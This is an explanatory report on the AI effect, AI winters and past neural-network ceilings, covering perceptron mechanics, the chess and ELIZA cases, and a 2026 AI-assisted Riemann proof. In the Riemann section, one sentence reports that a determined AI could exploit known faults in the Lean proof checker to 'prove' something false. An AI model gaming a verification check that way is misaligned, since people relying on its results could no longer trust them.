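# The AI effect, AI winters, and whether earlier neural-network ceilings predict the limits of current AI

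## Neural networks, symbolic AI and three kinds of ceiling

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that tries to make machines do tasks for which people use intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Researchers founded it at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Several times since, researchers or their funders have concluded that a method had reached a ceiling, a level of performance it could not pass. They suspected this of early neural networks called perceptrons at the end of the 1960s, of machine translation in 1966, of expert systems (programs that apply specialists' if-then rules) around 1990, and of larger neural networks later in that decade. More recently, critics have argued the same of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

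AI's record is hard to interpret for two reasons. People tend to stop calling a task intelligent, or a method AI, once machines do the task well, which is known as the AI effect. Funding for the field has also at times fallen sharply for years, in what researchers call an AI winter. Whether anyone can infer the limits of current systems from the earlier ceilings depends on what kind of limit each one was, and judging that takes some knowledge of how the systems work.

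### How a neural network computes

A neural network is a program that consists of simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit takes in several numbers and puts out one. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, works through a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of them 0 or 1. The unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and adds a further fixed number called the bias. If the total is above zero the output is 1, and otherwise it is 0:

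output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, otherwise 0

In the book's example, both weights are −2 and the bias is 3. The last column below is for a smoother version of the same unit.

| x₁ | x₂ | Total | Output with a threshold | Output with a smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.27 |

The threshold unit outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. Engineers call this function NAND, for "not and", and they can build any logical circuit from copies of it. A large enough network of such units could therefore, in principle, compute whatever an ordinary computer can. Neural networks are interesting because a training procedure can find the weights and biases from examples, without a programmer choosing them.

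A threshold makes it hard to train a unit through small corrections. If the bias of this unit rises from 3 to 3.9, none of the four outputs changes, but if it rises to 4.1, the last one flips from 0 to 1. The flip can't be predicted from the outputs alone. Later designers replaced the threshold with a curve such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the total. Its value is nearly 1 when the total is large and positive, nearly 0 when it is large and negative, and in between when it is near zero. A small change in a weight then produces a small change in the output, and its direction and size can be computed using calculus.

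Suppose the right answer for the inputs (1, 1) is 0. The smooth unit gives 0.27, so the error is 0.27. A standard correction multiplies that error by the steepness of the curve at that point (0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.20), by the input (here 1) and by a step size (say 1). The result is about 0.05. Each weight drops from −2 to −2.05, the bias drops from 3 to 2.95, and the output for (1, 1) falls from 0.27 to 0.24, closer to the target. The same step also lowers the output for (1, 0) from 0.73 to 0.71, although the right answer there is 1. So training goes through the examples many times, making a small correction for each, until the weights suit all of them reasonably well.

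Real networks stack units in layers, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. The layers between the network's input and output are called hidden layers. A weight in a hidden layer affects the final error only through the units after it, and backpropagation calculates how much each of these weights should change. In its standard form, Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s had a single layer of trainable weights, which limited what it could compute.

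### Rules written by hand

From the 1960s to the 1980s most AI researchers worked in another way. In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules, and the program draws conclusions from them. A rule for checking a computer order might run:

IF the order includes a disk drive AND no cabinet has a free slot, THEN add a cabinet to the order.

The program compares the conditions with the facts it holds. If they match, it adds a cabinet, and this new fact may trigger other rules about cables or floor space. The first release of XCON, a program that configured orders for the manufacturer DEC, had 480 rules of this general kind, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

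Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), describe symbolic AI and neural networks as "two quite different paradigms". They are partisans, having shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but their contrast is useful. In a symbolic program, the word "Tuesday" is a label whose meaning comes entirely from the facts and rules that link it to other labels. A neural network converts the word into a list of numbers, and training tends to give "Tuesday" and "Thursday" similar lists, so much of what the network learns about one day also applies to the other without anyone writing a rule about weekdays. The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) likens traditional software to a recipe, and notes that learning from examples suits problems too vague for step-by-step instructions, such as naming the objects in a picture.

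Engineers also correct errors differently in the two approaches. When an expert system made a mistake, an engineer could follow the chain of rules that led to it, ask the specialist what was wrong and rewrite a rule. This was slow and required skilled people. In *Between the Booms*, a later column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh observes that the weights of a statistically trained system have no documented correspondence to particular pieces of knowledge. Engineers can therefore seldom fix an error by changing a single line. The usual remedy is more training, which takes data and computing instead of specialists' time.

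A large language model is a very large neural network that developers first train to predict text. The text is split into pieces (words or parts of words), and each piece is converted into a list of numbers. Usually, the network gives a probability for every piece that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the piece that did come next more probable. Most of these models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. In each layer of a transformer, as Bengio and colleagues explain, the network calculates how closely each position in the text matches the others and blends in information from them in proportion to the match. After this first training, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, and many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A large language model can have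 more than a trillion adjustable numbers, according to the Nobel Prize's account, compared with three for the unit in the table above.

### Winters and ceilings

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Researchers were using the phrase, modeled on "nuclear winter", by 1984. Signs of a winter include declines in grants, investment and conference attendance. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* that after the boom of the 1980s, research grants became harder to win and combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. A ceiling, by contrast, is a limit on what a method can do, regardless of funding.

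Either can occur without the other. Speech recognition kept improving during the same winter. In 1984 an IBM system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand, though a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, personal computers could produce usable transcripts of continuous speech using methods from the same family. IBM did not regard this work as AI, so it was partly the label "AI" that fell out of favour in those years.

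In the 1970s, the opposite happened. Researchers applied new mathematical tools to central problems of AI, such as planning and reasoning, and found that many were "NP-complete" or worse, meaning that no known method can solve every case without the risk that running time will explode as the problem grows. Interest in AI rose anyway. Haigh's figures in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, also in Communications of the ACM, imply that membership in the main American computing society's special interest group on AI grew more than fivefold between 1969 and 1978, although other histories place a winter in that decade. Membership measures interest and is weak evidence about funding. Still, the two cases together suggest that funding and popularity are poor guides to whether a method has reached its limits.

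### Representation, training and resources

Teachers of machine learning commonly break the performance of a network into separate questions. Jeremy Bernstein, lecturing at MIT in 2024, put three to the class. Does the chosen design contain any network that fits the training data? If so, can training find it? And will it do well on data it has not met before? Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give the same division as an inequality. On average,

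excess error ≤ approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimization error

Excess error is how much worse the trained network does than the best possible predictor. Approximation error is the gap between that predictor and the best network the design allows. Optimization error is the gap, measured on the training examples, between the trained network and the best one the design allows. Statistical error arises because the training examples are a finite, imperfect sample of the cases the network will face. This report derives three kinds of ceiling from approximation, optimization and statistical error, and broadens the last to fit the history.

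A system has a **limit of representation** when no setting of its adjustable numbers would let it compute the task. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) points out that even infinite training data cannot bring the total error below the approximation error. But the limit applies only to a particular design. For example, Bernstein showed students a scatter of crosses and circles that no single straight line could divide. A one-layer network cannot sort them, but adding a second layer makes it possible.

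**A limit of training** means that a network has settings that would work well, but known training methods do not find them. Limits of this kind are hard to prove. Of the three approaches to error analysis that Jiao and colleagues review, two assume that training finds the best available network, and the third provides guarantees for specially structured networks under a specified training procedure. People who said that a network could not learn something were often generalising from failed attempts, and a better training method can succeed where earlier ones failed.

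**A limit of resources** means that the method would work but needs more data, computing or labour than anyone has. Statistical error covers only the shortage of data. The inequality does not include computing time or the labour of writing rules, which have held back AI at least as often. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a network of 30 units, each connected to every other, with 435 connections in total. He also tried 100 units, which would need 4,950 connections, but according to the Nobel Prize's account this was too much for the computer available.

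Limits of representation can be hard to separate from limits of resources. A network that could represent a function in theory may need too many units to be practical, and then the limit is one of resources. Mathematicians have proved that networks with even one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, given enough units of a suitable type. In a related theorem that Bernstein presented, the number of units grows roughly as (L/ε)^d, where L is the steepest slope the function may have, ε is the error allowed and d is the number of inputs. If L/ε is 10, a function of one input needs about ten units and a function of ten inputs needs about ten billion. A photograph has thousands of inputs. Bernstein warned the class that this was not necessarily the best possible result, and that a problem with more structure might need far fewer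 units.

The later sections sort each case by these three kinds of ceiling, and some cases involve more than one. The distinction matters because each kind has a different remedy. A limit of representation calls for a new design and a limit of training calls for a new method, but cheaper computers alone may be enough to overcome a limit of resources.

### Timeline

- **1956:** Researchers found the field of AI at a workshop at Dartmouth College.
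- **1957:** Frank Rosenblatt introduces the perceptron.
- **1966:** The ALPAC committee reports on machine translation in the United States.
- **1969:** Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*.
- **1973:** James Lighthill reports on AI research in Britain.
- **1986:** David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publish their article on backpropagation in *Nature*.
- **1987:** The market for specialised AI computers collapses.
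- **2012:** A deep neural network wins the ImageNet image-recognition competition.
- **2017:** Researchers introduce the transformer.
- **2026:** AI share prices fall.

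## The AI effect, from chess to the Riemann hypothesis

The AI effect matters to claims about ceilings because it changes how people judge progress. If people stop counting a task as intelligent whenever a machine learns to do it, the tasks that still count will always be ones machines cannot do, and the field will seem permanently stuck. AI researchers have complained about this since at least 1971, mostly in one-line sayings. More recently, psychologists have tested a related idea in experiments, with mixed results.

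### Sayings from 1971 to 2017

The best-known version is "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman credit it to John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", and all three rely on the same 2012 article. The attribution is weak, because Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, could trace it back only to October 2011, when Bertrand Meyer credited the remark to McCarthy, who had just died. The idea is at least forty years older than that. The table gives some of the wordings on O'Toole's list, with their dates.

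| Year | Who | Wording | What changes after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Bertram Raphael, according to Donald Michie | AI covers the problems that "we do not yet know how to solve properly" with computers | The label "AI" |
| 1979 | Pamela McCorduck | Critics respond to each success with "but that's not thinking" | Whether the task takes intelligence |
| 1979 | Larry Tesler, according to Douglas Hofstadter | "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" | The label "AI" |
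| 1982 | Anonymous | "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" | The label "AI" |
| 1985 | Severo Ornstein | A solved problem is "just another computer program" | The label "AI" |
| 1988 | Edward Feigenbaum, by attribution | "If it works, it isn't AI" | The label "AI" |
| 2017 | Tesler, according to Garry Kasparov | "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" | Whether the task takes intelligence |

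Some of these sayings are jokes, and a few can be read two ways. "If it's useful, it isn't AI", from May 1982, could equally be a complaint about critics who withhold credit or a jibe at a field that had produced little of use. Most of the people in the table worked in AI or elsewhere in computing, so their sayings are good evidence that insiders felt they got too little credit, but we can't infer much from them about how often anyone else changed their mind.

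Tesler's line survives in two versions with different meanings. In the 1979 version, a solved problem stops being AI, while in the 2017 version it stops counting as intelligence. One can happen without the other. O'Toole gives the example of symbolic mathematics. Early AI researchers wrote programs to factor polynomials and to integrate and differentiate formulas, so successfully that the subject moved out of AI and into the study of algorithms. Yet a student who can integrate a difficult formula by hand still seems clever.

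A third claim is that people change their idea of what it means to be human as machines improve. Psychologists also call this the "AI effect", so readers can easily mistake their results for a test of the sayings.

### Experiments on what people think makes them human

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who worked together at Stanford, published five studies in 2023 with 5,111 participants in all. They had noticed how people talked about AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's top players at the board game Go. Santoro recalled in an interview for *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) that people often seemed defensive and that conversation would turn to what the program could not yet do.

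The pair first listed 20 human attributes. They thought humans share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces. They thought the other ten, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love, were distinctive to humans. Two hundred people then rated how capable humans and AI were of each. The raters put humans ahead on all 20, by a little on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones.

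In the main experiment, about 800 people read one of two articles. Half read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the control group read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Trees are also impressive and nonhuman, so a difference between the groups is more likely to come from AI itself. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human, and those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Further studies examined whether people were instead reacting to any nonhuman thing they saw in human terms, or were guessing what the experimenters wanted. In the last study, merely mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the shift.

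Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would mark down the shared attributes, but people who had just read about AI's progress did not treat attributes such as logic as any less central to human nature. This result matters most for the older sayings, and it counts against them, because McCorduck's critics were supposed to downgrade exactly the abilities that machines had acquired. However, Santoro and Monin did not ask participants whether any particular task takes intelligence, and they measured opinions just after people read a short text, whereas the sayings are about changes over years. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they add that they collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened.

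Later experiments used different methods, so none is a direct replication. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports three experiments with 920 participants in China. In the first, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had remarkable "agency", the capacity to plan, communicate and think. A second group read that robots, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, were still in their infancy, and a third read nothing. All three rated how essential agency is to humans on a seven-point scale. The group that read about capable robots averaged 4.65, compared with 5.01 for those who read nothing and 5.20 for those who read about weak robots. Psychologists usually call gaps of this size, 0.46 and 0.59 standard deviations, medium-sized. In the second experiment, ratings of "experience", the capacity to feel, did not change.

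The rating of the shared ability fell and that of the distinctive one did not change, which is the opposite of Santoro and Monin's pattern. The Chinese team suggests that the earlier list included abilities, such as computation and detecting sounds, that people already rated low because they had long ascribed them to machines. The team also compared capable robots with weak ones, whereas Santoro and Monin compared AI with no AI. The rating scale is another reason for caution, because it ran from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans". A person who has just learned that robots can plan might move towards the robot end without having changed their view of people.

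Direct contact with language models may have a different effect. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), participants regarded agency and experience as less uniquely human after seeing a language model's answers, but rated their own agency and experience more highly than before. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that people's judgments of actual humans moved towards their lower judgments of machines, though less so when the machines had abilities unlike human ones. People seem to change their view of humanity when they think about AI, but the direction depends on the comparison and on how the experimenters put the question.

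Experiments on art come closer to the original sayings, because the work stays the same and only its stated maker changes. Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023), in *Defending humankind*, found that people assigned lower creative value to art they believed an AI had made, and that the reduction was larger among those who thought creativity uniquely human. In one experiment in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 789 participants rated the same two paintings for creativity. The researchers told some participants that people had made both paintings and others that an AI had made one. A lower rating for the same painting under an AI label cannot reflect a fault in the work, though it might reflect a sincere view that effort or intention is part of what makes art good.

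### Chess and Deep Blue

With chess, we can compare what people said before and after programs played it well, and in some cases the same person spoke both times. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing an early chess program, suggested that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Hofstadter was more exact in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he speculated that no program built only for chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

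In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by three and a half games to two and a half. It could only play chess. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead four moves, counting both sides, means examining about 35⁴ positions, or 1.5 million. Deep Blue could examine around 200 million positions a second. It scored them with a formula its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters, assumed each side would choose its best move, and skipped lines of play that could not affect the decision.

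Hofstadter had already changed his mind by then. In February 1996 an earlier version of Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov, who went on to win the match, and Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. A year later, the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the same comparison in that newspaper to argue the opposite, writing that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies.

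Kasparov also came to think less of Deep Blue's intelligence. After the 1996 match he wrote in *Time* that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table, but in his 2017 book *Deep Thinking* he likened Deep Blue's intelligence to a programmable alarm clock's. The philosopher John Searle denied in 1999 that Deep Blue understood chess, but his view had not changed. He had argued since 1980 that no program understands anything merely by manipulating symbols, and he had never offered chess as a test.

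Hofstadter's change of mind looks like a textbook case of the AI effect, but it was also the right response to the evidence. He had claimed that beating everyone at chess required general intelligence. Deep Blue then beat the champion, though it plainly lacked general intelligence, since it could not hold a conversation or even play draughts. Anyone who accepted both facts had to give up the claim.

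So a machine's success at a task may mean that the task was a poor test, but critics need evidence beyond the success itself to conclude this. For Deep Blue the evidence was good, because its engineers could explain how it chose moves and anyone could see how little else it did. If success alone were enough to show that a test was worthless, no result could ever count in a machine's favour.

### The Riemann hypothesis

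The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives an accessible version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each whole number x above 1 had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, one would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 in this case.

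On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The two had written it out in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library have verified the proof.

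Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. Just before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters on the site rarely update their numbers, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. When a user asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. On the evening before the announcement, someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years off. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, because AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis.

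These forecasts show that informed people thought the problem very hard, but not what they thought a solution would mean. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, as saying that the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. With earlier results, Yudkowsky adds, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. A problem named beforehand is much less open to that doubt. But Yudkowsky made the remark after the event, so it is weaker evidence of earlier opinion than a published prediction such as Hofstadter's. He expects the methods to carry over to anything that can be definitely tested, a limit that excludes much of what people do.

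Some of the objections that followed change the standard. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof should be something that people can share and understand. They acknowledge that this is a new ideal. Ordinary proofs, they explain, contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. Mathematicians are usually said to be able to trust them because someone could in principle rewrite each one as a formal proof, with every step explicit. Mathematicians have therefore widely regarded formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from a proof and adopt a different ideal.

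They can reasonably argue that the change is smaller than it looks. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, so mathematicians seldom had to say whether they valued certainty or understanding more. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Some mathematicians immediately objected that nobody could read the result. The demand for understanding is therefore at least fifty years old, though making it part of the definition of a proof is newer.

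The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) makes several kinds of objection. One is that no human being can claim to understand the document or take responsibility for it, which repeats a complaint about the four-colour proof. Another is that no mathematician can confirm "with full certainty" that the proof is correct. Given how De Toffoli and Duede describe ordinary proofs, this is a stricter standard than mathematicians apply to each other's work. Aaronson does mention known faults in Lean that a determined AI could exploit to "prove" something false. But he saw no sign of this here, and he noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had so far needed a retraction, while several without one had. The association's largest complaint is about the power of the few companies that control the machines. It calls for democratic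 oversight and urges mathematicians to keep their research independent of AI. This complaint applies however capable the machines are, and greater capability would make it more pressing.

Credit for the proof is a separate question. The association points out that the result builds on more than a century of human work. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes guiding the work to the right starting point, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". De Toffoli and Duede report an earlier dispute about how much people and AI each contributed to OpenAI's September proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. They also cite the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines that researchers drew up in June 2026, five months before the Riemann proof, which includes a commitment to "affirm the humanity of authorship".

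Aaronson's own reservation is that mathematicians will not be satisfied until they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years, but he does not discount the result for this reason. His title makes fun of people who did discount language models. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their colleagues, who argued that such models stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning.

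These critics place more weight on understanding, responsibility and human authorship. None of them maintains that the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be easy, or that proving it never took intelligence. That would have been the classic AI effect, as with Hofstadter and chess. Santoro and Monin's participants responded similarly, leaving their ratings of logic unchanged and raising their ratings of beliefs and relationships. A handful of published responses from the first days cannot show how opinion will develop, and some people moved sharply in the other direction. Within about a week, real-money prediction markets went from a 5% chance to more than 50% that P versus NP, another famous open problem, would be solved before 2028. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

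### The ELIZA effect

People can also credit a machine with too much. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. In its best-known form it imitated a psychotherapist, a clever choice because a therapist can keep a conversation going with almost no knowledge of the world. Bender (2026) describes the program's rules in *Artificial Intelligence*. Some swapped "I" and "you" and added a stock phrase, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Others responded to keywords, so "everybody" could trigger "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Many users still became attached to the program and believed it understood them. This tendency to read human qualities into a computer's output is called the ELIZA effect, and it troubled Weizenbaum enough that he wrote a book against it in 1976.

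ELIZA also showed that conversation is a better example of a poor test than chess. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether a machine thinks with a test of whether it can pass for a person in typed conversation. As Bender observes, fluent open-ended conversation would have seemed excellent evidence of thought at the time. By 1966, ELIZA had shown that a few rules could produce something that people took for conversation. Doubts about this test therefore predate ChatGPT by more than half a century, and a critic who raises them now is not necessarily moving the goalposts.

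Krašovec (2025) argues in *The AI effect today* that the AI effect and the ELIZA effect have a common source. People experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they assume that the two go together. They also freely attribute awareness to things such as puppets and cartoon characters, which is harmless while they know it is a game. If they call a truly capable machine intelligent, they feel pushed to call it aware too. They are sure it is not aware, so they deny that it is intelligent. Krašovec concludes that the ELIZA effect was common when AI was weak, and that the AI effect has become common because AI is now strong.

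The argument explains why discussions of intelligence so often turn into discussions of consciousness, but there is little evidence for it. Krašovec claims that critics always set their criteria after the fact, but Searle is a clear exception. Krašovec's own criterion has a similar problem. He defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous decisions suited to an environment, finds that modern neural networks meet this definition, and dismisses early symbolic AI as unintelligent because it only applied preset rules. The critics McCorduck described in 1979 made much the same complaint about the programs of their day.

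Survey evidence partly supports the idea that people now resist seeing minds in machines. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated ChatGPT as no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock. They rated AI systems' capacity to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants. But questionnaire answers may not match how people behave in conversation. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone found in a 2023 experiment that even brief exposure to ChatGPT made people attribute more of a mind to it. The same person might show the ELIZA effect while using a chatbot and the AI effect when asked about it afterwards.

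### Why researchers dropped the label "AI" and took it up again

In the 1990s many researchers also stopped calling their own work AI, because the term in a grant application reminded funders that the boom of the 1980s had ended in disappointment. John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* in 2005 that some computer scientists and engineers had avoided the term for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers. According to Bender, work on practical problems carries on through AI winters, often under other names, as IBM's speech recognition did. The names of several conferences now central to the field reflect this. The International Conference on Machine Learning (founded in 1980), Neural Information Processing Systems (1987) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (2013) all leave out "artificial intelligence".

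Programs also lost the AI label when they succeeded, as the sayings would predict. Nick Bostrom said in 2006 that much advanced AI had made its way into general applications, where people stopped calling it AI once it was useful and common enough. From the outside, this looks the same as avoiding the label on purpose. A company that sold speech recognition in 1998 without mentioning AI may have regarded it as ordinary software, or may have thought the term would put customers off.

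The label "AI" came back into use when it became an advantage again. Deep neural networks began to win image recognition competitions in 2012, and related methods soon worked for speech and translation, which gave researchers a reason to talk about one field again. Investors and customers followed, and chatbots then brought the term into everyday use. Bender thinks money has been the main influence on the label's use throughout. In her account, "AI" was a marketing term from its first appearance in 1955, when McCarthy and three colleagues needed a heading that would hold together a varied research proposal, appeal to a funder and set them apart from the rival field of cybernetics. In 2025, she writes, the term covered programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match faces and generate text. She argues that putting them all under one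 name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly.

Her point holds for much of that list, since a program that matches faces cannot predict the shape of a protein. It is less convincing for large language models, because a single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. But her list shows how much the use of the label "AI" has changed. Machine translation and automatic transcription are called AI again, although researchers in the 1990s often worked on them under other names.

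The return of the label fits poorly with the best-known saying. Large language models work well enough for people to use every day, and nearly everyone calls them AI. O'Toole himself suggests that the old attitude may be obsolete. Either way, the label is a bad measure of progress. A historian who counted only work called "AI" would underestimate progress in the 1990s and, because companies now use the term so freely, overestimate it in the 2020s.

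### Hidden progress and real limits

The AI effect can make a ceiling appear where there is none. A critic might list ten tasks that require intelligence, none of which a machine can do. Ten years later machines can do three of them, so the critic decides those three were never good examples and replaces them with harder ones. After another ten years machines can do four more of the original tasks, and the critic replaces those too. Machines score zero out of ten on each version of the list when it is drawn up, so anyone who sees only those scores will conclude that the field has stalled, although machines have learned seven of the original ten tasks. The remedy is to keep the first list and to fix the tasks and the pass mark before anyone knows the results. Hofstadter's 1979 prediction, which implied a ceiling for programs that only played chess, is valuable because it was specific enough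 to be proved wrong, as it later was.

The AI effect concerns what people call a system, so it doesn't show that any particular limit on what the system can do is unreal. A one-layer network could not sort Bernstein's crosses and circles even if every critic of neural networks had been inconsistent. Hofstadter's change of view on chess looks like moving the goalposts, but he was right that Deep Blue could not discuss poetry.

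The sayings are also a biased sample of past criticism, because they are about tasks that machines went on to master. When a critic in 1979 named a task that machines still could not do decades later, nobody had a reason to make up a saying about it. Someone who knows only the sayings will therefore overestimate how often critics have been wrong. A fair estimate would require a list of all the limits people proposed, including those that held, and a record of what each critic said before the outcome was known. It would also require knowing what kind of limit each critic had in mind, because a mathematical proof about one network design and a guess about what chess demands are very different grounds for predicting a ceiling.

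## The perceptron and what Minsky and Papert proved, 1957–1971

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that neural networks with a single layer of trainable weights cannot do certain simple-looking tasks. They also guessed that adding more trainable layers would not help. Later accounts often treat this guess as part of the proof, as though the book had shown that neural networks in general were a dead end. Minsky and Papert were criticising the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had been developing since 1957.

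### The Mark I

Rosenblatt worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, and Rosenblatt (1961) dates the US Office of Naval Research's support for the work there from July 1957. He wanted to understand how a brain could store memories across many cells at once. His team first simulated a perceptron on an ordinary computer and then built one as a machine, the Mark I, which was running by early 1960. It had three sets of units:

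- **400 sensory units.** These were photocells in a 20-by-20 grid behind a camera lens. Each one switched on if enough light fell on it.
- **512 association units.** Each received signals from up to 40 photocells. Some connections added to its total and others subtracted from it, and the unit switched on if the total reached a threshold.
- **Eight response units.** Each added up the signals from the association units wired to it and gave an output of 1 or 0.

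The wiring from the photocells to the association units was random, and training never changed it. Rosenblatt believed that the fine wiring of the brain was largely random too. His colleague David Block gave another reason for using random wiring: if a randomly wired network could learn, a carefully designed one surely could.

Only the signals from the association units to the response units were adjustable. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) explains that each association unit sent out a value that depended on its past success, and that these values were the machine's memory. Small electric motors changed the values by turning dials. To erase the memory, an operator turned a switch, waited about ten minutes for the motors to fall silent, then repeated the process at a second setting.

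The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). He writes that the Mark I filled a room, and that a machine of the same kind with thousands of weights would have been impractically large.

### The learning rule and the convergence theorem

Each association unit responded to a fixed part of the image, and training only decided how much its evidence should count. Rosenblatt's rule for a single response unit works like this:

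1. Show the machine an image and note whether the output is 0 or 1.
2. If the output is right, change nothing.
3. If the output is 0 and should be 1, raise the weight of every association unit that was on by a fixed amount.
4. If the output is 1 and should be 0, lower the weight of every association unit that was on by the same amount.
5. Go on to the next image, and keep going through the set until there are no more mistakes.

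In symbols, the change in each weight is

Δwᵢ = η(t − o)vᵢ

where t is the right answer, o is the output, vᵢ is 1 if association unit i was on and 0 if it was not, and η is the step size. Unlike the correction for a smooth unit, this rule needs no calculus, because it depends only on whether the answer was wrong and in which direction.

A unit with two inputs can learn the function "or", which is 1 if at least one input is 1. The weights and the bias all start at zero, the step size is 1, and the examples come round in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). The rule treats the bias as the weight of an input that is always on. It makes four corrections:

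| Input | Right answer | Output | New w₁ | New w₂ | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The totals for the four inputs are now 0, 1, 1 and 2. Only totals above zero give an output of 1, so every answer is right and the weights stop changing.

In 1960 Rosenblatt published what became known as the perceptron convergence theorem. If any setting of the weights gets every example right, his rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Novikoff's *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (1963) gave a short proof with a geometric interpretation. The usual modern version of the argument is as follows.

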